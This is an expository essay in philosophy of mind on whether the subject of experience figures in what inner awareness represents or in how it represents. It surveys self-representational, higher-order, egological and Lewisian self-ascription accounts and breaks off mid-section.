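# Whether the subject is part of what inner awareness represents or of how it represents

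## Inner awareness, content and mode

Inner awareness is a person's awareness of their own current experience. Someone with a stomach-ache is aware of a disturbance in the stomach. Many philosophers hold that this person is also aware of having the ache, usually without attending to it, and that this awareness makes the ache an ache *for* them. These philosophers disagree about whether the ache represents the person who has it, much as it represents the stomach, or involves the person in some way other than by representing them.

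The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* points out that a person with a stomach-ache does not first detect an unpleasant experience and then wonder whose it is. This is compatible both with the view that the subject is part of what inner awareness represents and with the view that the subject is part of how it represents. On the first view, the person might never wonder because the ache already represents its owner. On the second, the person might never wonder because the ache represents no owner, which leaves no room for doubt about who the owner is.

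### From an ache to a state that represents itself

Kriegel's *What is Inner Awareness?* borrows an exercise that brings inner awareness to the foreground. One person closes their eyes and spells "elephant" in their head while another asks whether the letters are upper or lower case, what colour they are and how much of the background they take up. Kriegel's own letters were pinkish white on near-black, and they stopped around the H. Such answers may be mistaken, but they do not feel arbitrary, and looking around the room would not provide them. Kriegel adds that if he had spelled the word while running down a corridor full of alarms and flashing lights, he would still have had something to report, but less of it and with less confidence. In that case his inner awareness would have been peripheral. A person absorbed in a conversation is aware of a stomach-ache in roughly this way, and Kriegel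 thinks such awareness is present throughout waking life.

Some philosophers doubt that inner awareness exists. They report that when they try to attend to an experience, they find only what it presents, such as a tomato and its redness, and not the seeing itself. Giustina argues against them in *A Defense of Inner Awareness* that people can recall only what they were aware of, and that they do recall their own experiences. A stronger claim is that a state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it. Giustina notes that philosophers such as Dretske and Tye, who explain consciousness by what experiences represent in the world, reject this principle, while it is central to several rival theories.

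One of those rivals, Kriegel's self-representational theory, starts by distinguishing two aspects of the ache. Its qualitative character is the way it feels, whether dull, gnawing or sharp, and this varies from one experience to the next. Its subjective character, or for-me-ness, is the fact that it is like anything at all for the person who has it. Every conscious experience has this subjective character.

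In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel hold that for-me-ness is part of how an experience feels, over and above the fact that some subject must have it. They reject the deflationary explanation, on which the for-me-ness of an ache is just the fact that the ache occurs in someone. Digestion occurs in someone too, but there need be nothing that it is like to digest.

Levine, reviewing Kriegel's *Subjective Consciousness* (2009), lays out Kriegel's argument from for-me-ness to self-representation. For an experience to be "for" a person is for the person to be aware of it, and to be aware of something is to represent it. So whenever a person has a conscious ache, some state of that person represents the ache. Higher-order theorists such as David Rosenthal agree so far, but say that this state is a separate thought about the ache. Kriegel says that the ache represents itself. In *Consciousness,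 higher-order content, and the individuation of vehicles*, Kriegel (2003) contrasts a state that represents its own occurrence with a state that is merely accompanied by a numerically distinct representation.

Kriegel prefers a one-state theory to the two-state theory, on which the higher-order thought is normally unconscious. Kriegel objects that for-me-ness would then never show up in experience, and nobody would have grounds for believing in it. Levine finds this weak, since a person could discover for-me-ness by introspecting, and finding it on every inspection would be decent evidence that it is there the rest of the time. Levine also raises a difficulty about how a state could represent itself. If representation is at bottom a causal relation, a state cannot represent itself, because states do not cause themselves. Kriegel therefore divides the conscious state into parts. One part represents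 another directly, and so represents the whole indirectly, as a picture of the front of a house can represent the house. Levine objects that Kriegel is still describing two states and only calling them one.

The finished theory, as Levine reports it, holds that a mental state has subjective character if and only if it is "non-derivatively, specifically, and essentially self-representing". *Non-derivatively* excludes borrowed meaning, such as that of words on a screen. *Specifically* requires that the state represent itself individually, not just as one of all the states its subject is now in. *Essentially* requires that the state represent itself as something like "this very state", much as speakers refer to themselves with "I" rather than with a description that happens to fit them.

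The "self" in "self-representing" is the state, not the person. Yet Levine, summing up an earlier stage of the same argument, says that a state has subjective character by being represented as a state *of the subject*. An ache that represents itself might also represent the person whose ache it is, but nothing in the formula guarantees that it does.

### What a state represents and how

Philosophers distinguish two aspects of any mental state when they ask what role the subject plays in inner awareness. The state's *content* is what it represents. Its *mode*, which Kriegel and others call "attitude", is how it represents that content.

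The word "how" is easy to misread, so Kriegel clarifies it carefully. The belief that the morning star is nice attributes niceness to the morning star. Niceness is therefore part of what the belief represents, even though "as nice" is one answer to the question of how it represents the star. Replacing "nice" with "far" produces a belief with a different content.

Another answer is that the belief represents Venus *as the morning star*, though it could have represented Venus as the evening star. Following Frege, philosophers call this a mode of presentation, a way of picking out an object. On many views, it too affects content. Someone who has not learned that the two are one planet can believe that the morning star is nice without believing that the evening star is.

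Even if the content includes both the property and the way of picking out the planet, the belief that the morning star is nice differs from the *desire* that the morning star be nice. The two have exactly the same content, but the belief represents it as true and the desire represents it as good. This is a difference in mode. Kriegel denies that it is a further difference in content, with the believer representing *that it is true that* the morning star is nice. He holds that the belief is about a planet and its niceness, not also about truth, because representing something as true is just what believing is.

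In *The Three Circles of Consciousness*, Kriegel argues that the same distinction applies to experiences. He compares seeing rain with remembering and with visualizing indistinguishable rain. What it is like differs in each case, and he denies that content can explain the difference. This is more contentious than the point about belief and desire. Philosophers who think there is nothing more to how an experience feels than its content will look for a difference in how the rain itself appears. If they are right, mode cannot contribute to what an ache is like, and an account that puts the subject in the mode cannot explain for-me-ness as something felt.

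### Two questions about inner awareness

The question of whether inner awareness is a matter of content or of mode can be understood in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

The *ache*, the whole conscious state, represents a disturbance in the stomach. Is its inner awareness part of what the ache represents, so that the ache represents itself as well as the stomach, or part of how the ache represents the stomach?

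Kriegel and David Woodruff Smith disagreed over whether the subject is part of what inner awareness represents or of how it represents. In a 2003 article, *Intrinsic Theory and the Content of Inner Awareness*, Kriegel argued that inner awareness is "an aspect of the content of conscious states". His model derives from Franz Brentano, who held that when a person hears a sound, the sound is the primary object and the hearing itself is the secondary object. On this model, a conscious state presents both the world and itself, but with less attention to itself.

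Smith (2016), in *The Several Factors of (Self-)Consciousness*, places inner awareness in the mode of an experience rather than its content. He describes watching a bird come down to a feeder: "Phenomenally in this very experience I now here see that swooping woodpecker." Only the last three words present an object. The rest characterize how the seeing goes on, and Smith identifies inner awareness with one factor among them, "in this very experience". An ache would be described the same way: phenomenally, in this very experience, I now here feel that disturbance in the stomach. The ache has one object, the stomach, and inner awareness characterizes the feeling of it.

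Smith's terms can mislead. He calls the part of an experience that presents its object the "mode of presentation" and the rest the "modality of presentation", so his *modality* corresponds to mode in the distinction between mode and content. He also follows Husserl in counting both parts as content in a wide sense. He excludes inner awareness only from content in the narrow sense, meaning what the state presents.

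In *The case for intrinsic theory XI*, Natsoulas (2004) examined Kriegel's rebuttals of three arguments for Smith's position and two arguments Kriegel had made against it, and found none of them compelling. Kriegel's thesis could still be true even if these arguments fail, so the exchange did not settle the dispute.

Phenomenologists in the tradition of Husserl and Sartre would object to a more basic assumption on Kriegel's side of the dispute. They agree with Brentano that hearing and the awareness of hearing are one state, but they deny that the hearing is in any sense an *object* of that awareness. On their view, a person lives through an experience without observing it. Kriegel finds this mysterious and would accept it only as a last resort. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he also concedes that inner awareness is far more intimately related to the experience than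 an ordinary representation is to what it represents. It is therefore unclear how much the two positions differ.

The other question is about *inner awareness* taken by itself. If it does have a content, and the ache is part of that content, is the person who has the ache part of it too?

Someone can answer "content" when asked about the ache and "mode" when asked about the person, because the first question concerns what the ache contains and the second concerns what the representation within it contains. A newspaper page can include a photograph that does not show the photographer, even though where the photographer stood determines its angle. Likewise, the ache can include a representation of itself that need not include the person. Kriegel holds this combination of views. He still maintains, as he did in 2003, that every conscious experience contains a representation of its own occurrence.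 In his later work he adds that this representation has the experience as its content and that its mode is to represent the experience as occurring now, in me.

The combination is odd because belief and desire are modes of whole states. The ache would have to represent the stomach in one mode and itself in another, since Kriegel takes perception to represent things as here and now, and inner awareness to represent them as now and in me. Dividing the ache into parts, each with its own mode, would remove the oddity, but Levine thinks this division turns a single state into two.

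A self-representationalist can also put both the ache and the person into the content. For Smith, the question about the person takes a different form, because on his account inner awareness has no separate content for a person to belong to. In his formula, "I" and "in this very experience" are separate factors, and he allows that either may be present without the other. He suggests that in deep meditation the sense of "I" may disappear while consciousness remains.

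### Awareness of the ache, of oneself, and of the ache as one's own

A related distinction concerns what inner awareness is awareness of. Barbieri, in *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?*, draws it for unattended awareness, which involves no introspection or concepts and does not present the experience as an object to inspect. On a *non-egological* view, a subject who undergoes an experience is aware in this way of the experience only, and the awareness is best expressed by the anonymous sentence "this mental state is occurring". On an *egological* view, the subject is aware of both the experience and the subject undergoing it, and the awareness is best expressed by "I am in this mental state" or "my mental state is occurring". Without the word "only", every egological view would also count as non-egological, since awareness of oneself and one's ache includes awareness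 of the ache. Barbieri defends the egological view.

Barbieri's two egological sentences are not quite equivalent, and Guillot (2016) explains why in *I Me Mine*. She gives separate meanings to "for-me-ness", "me-ness" and "mineness", which philosophers writing about subjective character use as if they were synonyms.

*For-me-ness*, in her restricted sense, is the special awareness a subject has of an experience just by having it. She writes this relation between a subject *s* and an experience *x* as $R_1(s,x)$. *Me-ness* is the subject's awareness of herself in having the experience, $R_2(s,s)$. *Mineness* is her awareness of the fact that the experience is hers, $R_3(s,[R_1(s,x)])$. For an ache, the three are awareness of the ache, awareness of oneself while it aches, and awareness of the ache as one's own.

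Guillot's main claim is that for-me-ness does not entail me-ness or mineness. When a person sees a table, the table appears to that person, but nobody concludes from this alone that the person is also aware of themselves. There seems to be no reason to draw that conclusion when the person feels an ache instead.

A defender of the entailment might reply that conscious awareness is special and always takes in the subject as well as the object. Guillot grants that this could be true. But it is a substantial claim that needs evidence, and the bare notion of an experience's being "for" someone does not provide any. Some philosophers, including Zahavi and Kenneth Williford, hold that the self is identical to the experience or to some feature of it. If so, awareness of the ache is already awareness of the self, and the entailment holds. But this view needs its own defence, because people ordinarily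 say they have had experiences that are now over, which makes little sense if they are identical to those experiences.

Me-ness does not obviously entail for-me-ness either. A pianist might be aware of their own fingers, feet and breathing throughout a piece, as well as of the tune, yet never be aware of the *experience* of playing. Guillot finds nothing incoherent in this description, though she does not endorse it. It suits philosophers who think that experiences themselves never appear to their subjects.

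In these terms, a non-egological view accepts only for-me-ness, while an egological view adds me-ness, mineness or both. Neither label fits Kriegel's later position well. He denies that the self is part of what a person is inwardly aware of, which sounds non-egological, but an awareness that represents an ache as occurring *in me* is hardly anonymous. Zahavi is hard to classify for the same reason. Barbieri quotes him as a spokesman for the egological view, but Zahavi and Kriegel write that the "me" in for-me-ness belongs primarily to how something is experienced rather than to what is experienced. Two philosophers can therefore agree that inner awareness involves its subject and still disagree about whether it represents one.

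There are three competing accounts of the subject's place in inner awareness. On the first, an ache represents the person who has it, so the content of inner awareness includes both the person and the ache. On the second, the content is a property, such as having an ache now, and the awareness is first-personal because the person ascribes that property to themselves. On the third, neither the ache nor the awareness of it represents the person, and whose ache it is depends on the mode of representing, or on the circumstance (the world, time and individual) relative to which the representation is correct or incorrect.

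## The view that experience represents its subject

If an ache represents the person who has it, anyone inwardly aware of the ache is also aware of themselves. Barbieri notes in *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?* that self-representational theorists disagree on this point. Kriegel holds that a conscious state represents itself, while Miguel Ángel Sebastián proposed in 2012 that it represents the self. Most higher-order theorists, who hold that a separate thought makes the person aware of the ache, think this thought also represents the person. For Rosenthal, an ache is conscious when the person has a thought to the effect that *I* am in this very state.

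It is easy to slip from awareness of a state to awareness of the person who is in it. In support of the principle that a state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, point out that nobody calls a feeling conscious if the person is wholly unaware of *having* it. Sebastián, in *Being Self-Involved Without Thinking About It*, instead says that a state's being conscious consists in one's being conscious of *being in* that state. Both phrases sound as if they describe awareness of the person as well as the state. But people switch freely between these phrases and "conscious of the state", so ordinary usage cannot settle whether inner awareness includes its subject.

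### The argument from description

The simplest reason to think that experience includes its subject is that it seems to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James as saying, "I am always at the same time more or less aware of myself". In *Phenomenally Mine*, Howell and Thompson (2016) report a more recent version, in which some philosophers insist that eating chocolate is like something *for me* and that this is as present in the experience as the taste of the chocolate.

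Such observations cover only the people who make them, and infants and animals may have experiences that lack whatever James noticed in his. Barbieri therefore presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Ordinary adults find themselves included in their awareness of their own experiences. According to the argument, the best explanation is that such awareness includes its subject by nature, and therefore does so in every creature that has it.

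Barbieri shares the observation but does not base his argument on it, because he sees no way to show that someone who reports otherwise is wrong. Hume looked for a self and found only perceptions, as Rosenthal recalls at the start of *Being conscious of ourselves* (2004), and some people report experiences in which they lose all sense of self. A defender of the observation can say that these people overlooked something faint, but they can answer that the defender is reading a theory into the experience.

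O'Conaill (2022), in *Subjectivity and Non-Objectifying Awareness*, thinks that the subject appears in some experiences but not in others. A person who feels guilty is aware of themselves as having done wrong and as feeling guilty about it. A person who wonders whether quarks have parts, or imagines the universe before there was life, need not appear in their own experience. This contrast points to a further difficulty for the argument, because guilt is about the person who feels it, and so the person may enter the experience through what guilt represents rather than through inner awareness. To support the egological view, a description of the experience would have to separate these two sources, and it is hard to see how introspection could do that.

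### The argument from first-person thought

Other defenders start from how people think about themselves. When someone thinks "I am late", the concept "I" cannot fail to refer to the thinker, and the thinker knows that it does. Descriptions lack these guarantees, since a person can think about the winner of the raffle without knowing that they won it. Thor Grünbaum, Zahavi and Howell have argued that nobody could think of themselves as "I" without a more basic self-awareness that does not use that concept.

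Barbieri objects that Tomis Kapitan, a long-standing defender of the non-egological view, argues in much the same way for a different conclusion. Kapitan holds that awareness of one's *experiences* makes first-person thinking possible. To see how this could work, suppose that people can be inwardly aware only of their own aches. Someone who thinks "I have an ache" whenever they are inwardly aware of one will then always be right, without having to pick out the person who has it. An egologist will reply that this explains why the thought is true, but not how the thinker understands whom it is about. The egologist must then explain how representing a person at an earlier stage would produce that understanding.

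Howell's own conclusions in *Self Knowledge and Self Reference* (2006) make it harder to explain first-person thought by saying that experience represents its subject. He concludes that the most basic I-thoughts seem not to require knowledge of their object, and that such knowledge is not enough for them either. If they don't require this knowledge, perhaps they don't require prior awareness of oneself, though a defender may insist that awareness is less than knowledge. The second conclusion is more awkward for the view, because if no amount of knowledge about a person adds up to an I-thought, it is unclear why an experience that merely represents that person should do better. Howell finds the result seemingly paradoxical, and he would rather not treat self-reference as inexplicable. First-person thought therefore needs an explanation, and neither side has yet shown that only its view can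 provide one.

### Rosenthal's argument and Barbieri's repair

Rosenthal offers an argument that avoids both disputes. In a 1997 paper, he argues that a person who is aware of a conscious state is aware of it as a token, such as a particular ache, and not just of the type *ache*. He adds that nobody can be aware of a particular mental state without being aware of the one whose state it is, so anyone who is aware of an ache is also aware of the person who has it.

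Barbieri thinks the claim about tokens is hard to deny. Even the sentence "this mental state is occurring", which mentions no subject, seems to refer to a particular state, and awareness of a type would plausibly require more of a creature than awareness of an instance. The claim about the bearer is the problem, because Rosenthal gives no reason for it independent of his own theory. One reason might be that who has an ache partly determines which ache it is, and so distinguishes it from someone else's exactly similar ache.

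Kriegel replied in 2009 that a person can be aware of a token state as a particular without being aware of what makes it the token it is. He allowed that this might not hold for purely intellectual awareness. But inner awareness is more like perception, where it does seem to hold. Someone who looks at one of two indistinguishable coins sees that coin without seeing anything that makes it that coin rather than the other.

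In 2025 Barbieri tried to explain what kind of thing a mental state is, which Rosenthal had not done. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Michael Thau. An *instantial state* is a thing's having a property, such as a tomato's being red, and is not a second item beside the thing. An *internal state* is more like a part of a thing, or the condition of a part, such as a state of a brain or of a physical computing machine. People are in their mental states if those states are instantial, whereas the states are in people if they are internal.

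On the instantial view, an ache consists of a subject, a mental property and a time. One can write it as $[s, F, t]$, where subject $s$ has property $F$ at time $t$.

1. Inner awareness is awareness of the subject's own particular mental state.
2. Particular mental states are instantial states of the subject.
3. Instantial states have the subject among their constituents.
4. So inner awareness involves awareness of the subject.
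5. Self-awareness that involves awareness of the subject is egological.
6. So inner awareness is egological.

Barbieri calls this argument clearly valid, but strictly the step from (3) to (4) needs another premise, that anyone aware of an instantial state is aware of its constituents. He defends that premise separately.

His case for (2), that mental states are instantial, is indirect. Everyone already accepts that people are in pain and see the sky, but mental particulars inside people are an additional assumption, so he puts the burden of proof on those who posit them. Everyday explanations of behaviour don't require them either. Following Helen Steward, he takes "believes that it will rain" to express a property of a person, and a person's having that property can be causally relevant to what they do.

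He also objects to the order of explanation that follows from positing internal states. If an ache is a particular inside a person, the person is conscious because the ache is. Philosophers who believe in for-me-ness usually say the reverse, that the ache is conscious because the person is aware of it. Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker go further and hold that psychological words such as "conscious" apply only to whole creatures, and Barbieri agrees.

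Kriegel could resist this, since he already explains the person's awareness of the ache by a feature of the ache. Besides, the existence of instantial states does not show that inner awareness is awareness *of them*. When someone's stomach aches, there may be both the fact that they are in pain and an event inside them that makes it so. Barbieri acknowledges that his support for (2) is defeasible.

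### From the whole to its constituents

Suppose (2) is true anyway. Howell has objected that what belongs to a mental state metaphysically need not appear in experience. Someone who hears Merlin the cat meow is aware of a sound that Merlin makes. But if they don't know that cats meow, they are aware of Merlin only in a very weak sense. A person aware of an ache might, in the same weak sense, count as aware of the person who has it.

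Barbieri grants that a property and its bearer are different things, so someone can be aware of one without being aware of the other, but he denies that this affects his argument. On his view a mental state is a fact, or something like one, rather than a property, and a fact is nothing over and above its constituents. He thinks it makes little sense to say that someone is aware of a fact but not of what constitutes it.

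Howell also has an example for facts and events. A person can perceive the sun rising before it comes over the horizon by noticing the eastern sky grow brighter. Barbieri answers that this person perceives only an effect, and needs to know what causes it to be aware of the sunrise. Inner awareness is direct and involves no such inference.

This deals with the sunrise, but one failed counterexample does not establish the principle, and there may be a better one. Suppose a child who has never heard of air feels a room getting warmer. The fact is that the air in the room is rising in temperature, and the child feels the warming without inferring anything. Yet the child may find nothing in the experience that presents air as what is warming. Barbieri could insist that the child is aware of the air without recognising it. But then awareness of a constituent requires almost as little as awareness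 of Merlin, and (4) no longer implies that the subject shows up in experience.

The time at which a person has an ache raises a similar problem, since it too is a constituent of the ache. If awareness of the ache represents all the ache's constituents, it represents the time. Perhaps it does, as *now*. But perhaps the awareness just happens at that time without representing it. Anyone who accepts this about the time could also say that the awareness belongs to the person without representing them.

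Even if Barbieri succeeded completely, someone who thinks that an ache *represents* its subject would still need to argue for that claim. Barbieri uses "content" and "object" loosely, for whatever a person is aware of, and stays neutral on whether inner awareness is a kind of representation.

### "Now it is painful"

O'Conaill develops an account on which the content of inner awareness does not include the subject. He assumes much the same view of experiences as Barbieri, on which an experience is a subject's having a certain property. The two can therefore agree about premises (2) and (3) and still disagree about (4).

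O'Conaill starts from the sentences that Peter Strawson called feature-placing. "Now it is raining" reports a feature and a time without attributing the rain to any particular thing. O'Conaill describes a kind of awareness with contents of this sort, such as "red here" or "chirping there". It registers general features, where or when they occur, and how they vary, but not that a particular thing is the same one encountered earlier. A creature with only this kind of awareness could notice chirping here and then chirping there, but could not tell one travelling bird from two stationary ones.

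In inner awareness, the features are phenomenal properties, which help to make up what an experience is like. People encounter them in only one dimension, time. The contents are "now it is painful", "it is painful again" and "pain is increasing". O'Conaill borrows an example from Mark Textor, in which someone has a pressing headache and then a pulsating one. They notice the change, but they are not aware of one headache that first appears one way and then another. They would have to reflect to pick out the headache as a single thing with a history.

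O'Conaill argues that the place of a stomach-ache belongs to what the ache represents and not to the awareness of the ache, although the ache might seem to need a place as well as a time, since it hurts *there*. A stomach can be damaged, but there is nothing it is like *for the stomach* to hurt. People also feel pain in limbs they have lost, and a missing limb cannot have any properties. He therefore separates felt painfulness, which belongs to the person's experience, from the bodily condition that the experience locates in a part of the body.

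Barbieri objects to an earlier version of this proposal. He claims that "now it is painful" and "now it looks red" describe what an experience is about, not the experience itself. If so, awareness with these contents is awareness of things like stomachs and tomatoes, and it is hard to see what makes it *inner*.

The sentences are ambiguous, since "It is painful" can describe a stomach. But the objection fits "red here" better than "now it looks red", because a person who says that something *looks* red has already said something about how it appears to them. And because O'Conaill distinguishes felt painfulness from a bodily condition, he has a feature of the experience to put into the content, even if English lacks an unambiguous sentence for it. Barbieri could make a subtler complaint. Felt painfulness is by definition what something is like for someone, so perhaps nobody could encounter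 it without encountering that someone. But he would have to show that whatever defines a property also appears to those who encounter it, and the example of warm air counts against that.

Barbieri might also raise Rosenthal's point about tokens, since "now it is painful" refers to no particular pain. O'Conaill answers that people can be aware of particular things without picking them out as particulars. A passenger on a fast train passing a crowded platform may see many of the people on it individually, yet be unable to recognise any of them later. Likewise, a person can be aware of a particular ache through a content that includes only painfulness and a time.

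O'Conaill allows that inner awareness represents the subject in some cases, such as guilt. A person is inwardly aware only of their own experiences, so inner awareness can represent one privileged individual without having to tell individuals apart. "I feel pain" therefore locates the pain no further than "pain now" does, because within inner awareness the question of whether someone else has the pain cannot arise. Allowing these cases makes his view less tidy, but it also means that the fact that the subject sometimes appears is no evidence that it always does.

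### Representing someone who happens to be oneself

The physicist Ernst Mach once boarded a bus and noticed a man getting on from the other side. He thought the man looked like a shabby schoolmaster, not realizing that he was seeing himself in a mirror. Mach's thought represented Mach, but he was not aware of himself *as* himself.

Suppose Mach has a stomach-ache, and the ache represents Mach. It is not obvious why this should make him aware of himself as himself when the sight in the mirror did not. He would have to recognise that he is the person the ache represents. He could do this if the ache represented someone with a certain feature and he already knew that he himself had that feature. But that knowledge would be awareness of himself as himself, which is what needed explaining. If a further representation explains it, the same problem arises for that representation, and so on without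 end. If something other than a representation explains it, then the ache did not make Mach aware of himself by representing him.

Sydney Shoemaker argued that nobody could discover that some object is themselves unless they already had some awareness of themselves. In the 1960s, Dieter Henrich, whose followers became known as the Heidelberg school, found a similar argument in Fichte, and Manfred Frank has used it against self-representational theories. According to the school, such theories fail to meet the *de se constraint*, from the Latin for "about oneself". In the formulation Barbieri quotes, a state is self-conscious only if "the representing is directed at the represented as at itself".

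The objection still applies to Kriegel's account, which leaves the person out, since a state that represents itself might also fail to represent itself *as* itself. Kriegel tries to meet the constraint by requiring that the state represent itself "essentially", much as a speaker uses "I". Frank thinks that no representation can meet it. In his view, the most basic self-consciousness contains no ego and no division between what represents and what is represented. Barbieri, who defends the presence of the subject, still finds the objection to representational accounts "particularly compelling", but he does not try to settle the matter.

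The regress depends on the assumption that a person must *identify* the individual represented as themselves. This is true of a figure in a mirror, but less clearly of "I". *Guarantee and Reflexivity* (2020) begins with two of Oedipus's thoughts. Before he learns the truth, he thinks that the solver of the Sphinx's riddle killed Laius. Later he thinks "I killed Laius!" Both thoughts are about Oedipus, but only the later one is self-conscious. A simple explanation is that "I" follows a rule by which it refers to whoever is thinking the thought. Oedipus does not have to find out who that is for the rule to apply. A defender of the first account could say that an ache represents its subject through a component that follows a similar rule.

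### How the "I" of a higher-order thought refers

Rosenthal needs a component that represents the subject, because on his theory a thought like "I am in pain" makes the pain conscious. Many theorists take these thoughts to be *essentially indexical*. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2020), in *Essentially Indexical Higher-Order Thoughts and Dispositions of Inexistent Mental States*, takes this to mean that the thought somehow picks out the individual who has it.

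The subject that experience represents is an ordinary human being. Rosenthal's *Awareness and Identification of Self* defends something in the spirit of the everyday view that the self is simply the creature that walks, talks, sleeps and eats. Hume's failure to find a self is then no problem for the theory, since nobody should expect to find a living human being among their perceptions. The theory may also help explain what Rosenthal's *Unity of Consciousness and the Self* describes as the compelling sense that all of a person's conscious states belong to one subject. If each higher-order thought ascribes its state to "I", it is not surprising that the states seem to have a common owner.

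A rule that makes "I" refer to the thinker determines whom the thought is about, but doesn't explain what it takes for the thinker to be aware of that individual as themselves. According to *Drop it like it's HOT* (Sebastián, 2018), Rosenthal's answer is that a person who thinks "I am in pain" is disposed to identify the individual the thought refers to as the individual who has that thought. They need not make this identification each time something hurts.

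Sebastián argues that this leads to a vicious regress. The identifying thought might be "the individual to whom that thought refers is the individual who has it". But anyone else could accept this too, and a person could accept it without realising that they are the individual in question, just as Oedipus could think about the solver of the riddle without realising that he was the solver. Alternatively, the identifying thought might be "*I* am the individual who has that thought". This is first-personal, but it contains another "I", and awareness of oneself through that "I" must rest on a disposition to have yet another thought. Each new thought is more complicated than the last. Human beings have limited cognitive capacities, so at some point they can no longer have the thought that the next disposition requires, and the self-awareness at every earlier step, which depends on that disposition,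 fails too.

Rosenthal might reply that a single general ability is enough. Someone who knows how to add is in some sense able to add numbers too long to hold in mind. Similarly, someone who has mastered "I" may be ready to treat any I-thought as a thought about its thinker, whether or not they could get through the entire series. This is a reasonable way to stop the regress, but it means that the general ability can no longer consist in identifying one individual with another, since each first-personal identification would presuppose the ability. It would have to consist in something else, such as the thinker's readiness to act on I-thoughts, as when Mach realises that he is the shabby man and can then straighten his own coat.

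Rosenthal's reply explains how a higher-order thought could refer to the right person, but not yet how that person is aware of themselves as themselves. If readiness to act explains this self-awareness, a thought can still represent its subject, but the thought's first-person character comes from how the thinker uses it.

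## The view that first-person content is a self-ascribed property

Mach knew that a shabby man was boarding the bus, but not that he himself was the man. The second account explains what Mach was missing without adding a representation of Mach to his thought. On this account, the content of a first-person thought is a property, such as being shabby. The thought is first-personal because the thinker *self-ascribes* the property, meaning that they take themselves to have it.

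### A shopper and two gods

The philosopher John Perry followed a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, until he realised that he was the shopper. Paul, in *First personal modes of presentation and the structure of empathy*, quotes Perry's description of what changed. He had rightly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he had not believed that *he* was. Only the second belief gave him a reason to look in his own cart.

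Perry may have lacked a piece of information. He knew his own name, so anyone could have helped him by saying that the shopper was John Perry. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes a case in which no such information is missing. Two gods know which possible world they live in, and therefore know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because each sees every part of the world equally well and so cannot tell where he is seeing it from.

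If one of the gods learned that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than he did before. But he already knew every true proposition, so what he learned cannot be a proposition.

### From sets of worlds to centred worlds

Lewis starts his argument from a view he once held, that people believe propositions and that a proposition is a set of possible worlds. The proposition that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is the set of worlds where it does. Someone who believes it takes their own world to be one of these. Lewis points out that this is already a belief about oneself, since the believer self-ascribes the property of living in a world where the glue dissolves in acetone.

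Lewis also treats a property as a set, the set of all possible individuals that have it. Each proposition corresponds to exactly one property, that of inhabiting a world where the proposition is true. Properties can therefore replace propositions as the objects of belief without loss, but some properties correspond to no proposition. For example, one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other does not, although they share a world, so no set of worlds corresponds to the property of living there. Lewis concludes that the god who finds out where he lives comes to self-ascribe a property that corresponds to no proposition.

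One might object that the gods do not know every proposition. Suppose there is another world exactly like theirs, except that the gods have changed places. A god who cannot tell which mountain he is on may not know which of these worlds is his. Lewis answers that even if the god could rule out the other world, he still would not know which of the two mountains in his own world he was on. He would know the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he would not know that his sentence expresses it, because he does not know who he is.

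Lewis has another argument, which does not need omniscient gods. A madman called Heimson, whom Lewis also takes from Perry, believes that he is David Hume. Hume believed the same of himself. Suppose their heads match in every way relevant to what they believe. Lewis thinks we assign objects to beliefs in order to describe states of the head by their causes and effects, so he assigns the two men's beliefs the same object. If that object were a proposition, it would be true or false in the world they share, so both men would be right or both would be wrong. But Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. The property of being Hume gives the correct result, because both men self-ascribe it and only Hume has it.

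Ninan (2013), in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, makes the link with action clearer with an example. Two people each believe "A bear is attacking me", and both think the best defence is to curl up and keep still. Both will curl up, even if one is only facing a man in a bear suit. Their beliefs play the same role in producing behaviour, so on Lewis's principle they have the same content, though only one belief is true.

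Many philosophers state Lewis's view in terms of *centred worlds*, an idea he credits to W. V. Quine. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Picking out the worlds in which the cat is on the roof does not fully specify what he wants, because some worlds contain two such cats, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, and he wants to be in such a world only as the first. Quine therefore considered marking a point in each world to show where the cat is, but he did not adopt this theory.

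In Ninan's version, a centred world is a triple of a world, a time and an individual who exists in that world at that time. The content of "I have a stomach-ache" is a set of these triples:

$$A = \{(w, t, x) : x \text{ has a stomach-ache at } t \text{ in } w\}$$

A person $s$ who believes $A$ at time $t$ in world $w$ is right if and only if $(w, t, s)$ belongs to $A$. Everyone who thinks "I have a stomach-ache" believes $A$. $A$ singles out neither a person nor a time, so the account treats "now" the same way as "I". Lewis regards a set of centred worlds and a property as two ways of describing the same content.

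The marked individual matters when people decide what to do. Lewis borrows Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Suppose Lingens works out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is at Stanford and must go downstairs to get out, and the other is at Harvard and must go up. A world in which both go down is good for one of them and bad for the other. Lingens cannot decide what to do just by ranking worlds, because he needs to distinguish two possibilities within a single world.

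Lewis also explains thoughts about other people and things by self-ascription. A person ascribes a property to something under a description by standing in a certain relation to that thing alone and self-ascribing the property of standing in that relation to exactly one thing, which has the ascribed property. Mach, for example, saw a man across the bus and self-ascribed the property of seeing a shabby man there. His thought was about Mach because Mach was the man he saw, but it was not first-personal because he did not self-ascribe the property of *being* shabby.

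This view seems to avoid the regress that threatens the first account, because a content that is only a property does not represent anyone whom the thinker would have to recognise as themselves. But the regress would return if self-ascribing a property meant picking out an individual, recognising that individual as oneself and then ascribing the property to them.

### What self-ascription contributes

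Holton (2015), in *Primitive Self-Ascription*, divides Lewis's account into the claim that the objects of thought are properties and the claim that thinkers relate to these properties by self-ascribing them. Lewis focuses mostly on the first claim, but Holton argues that the second is crucial.

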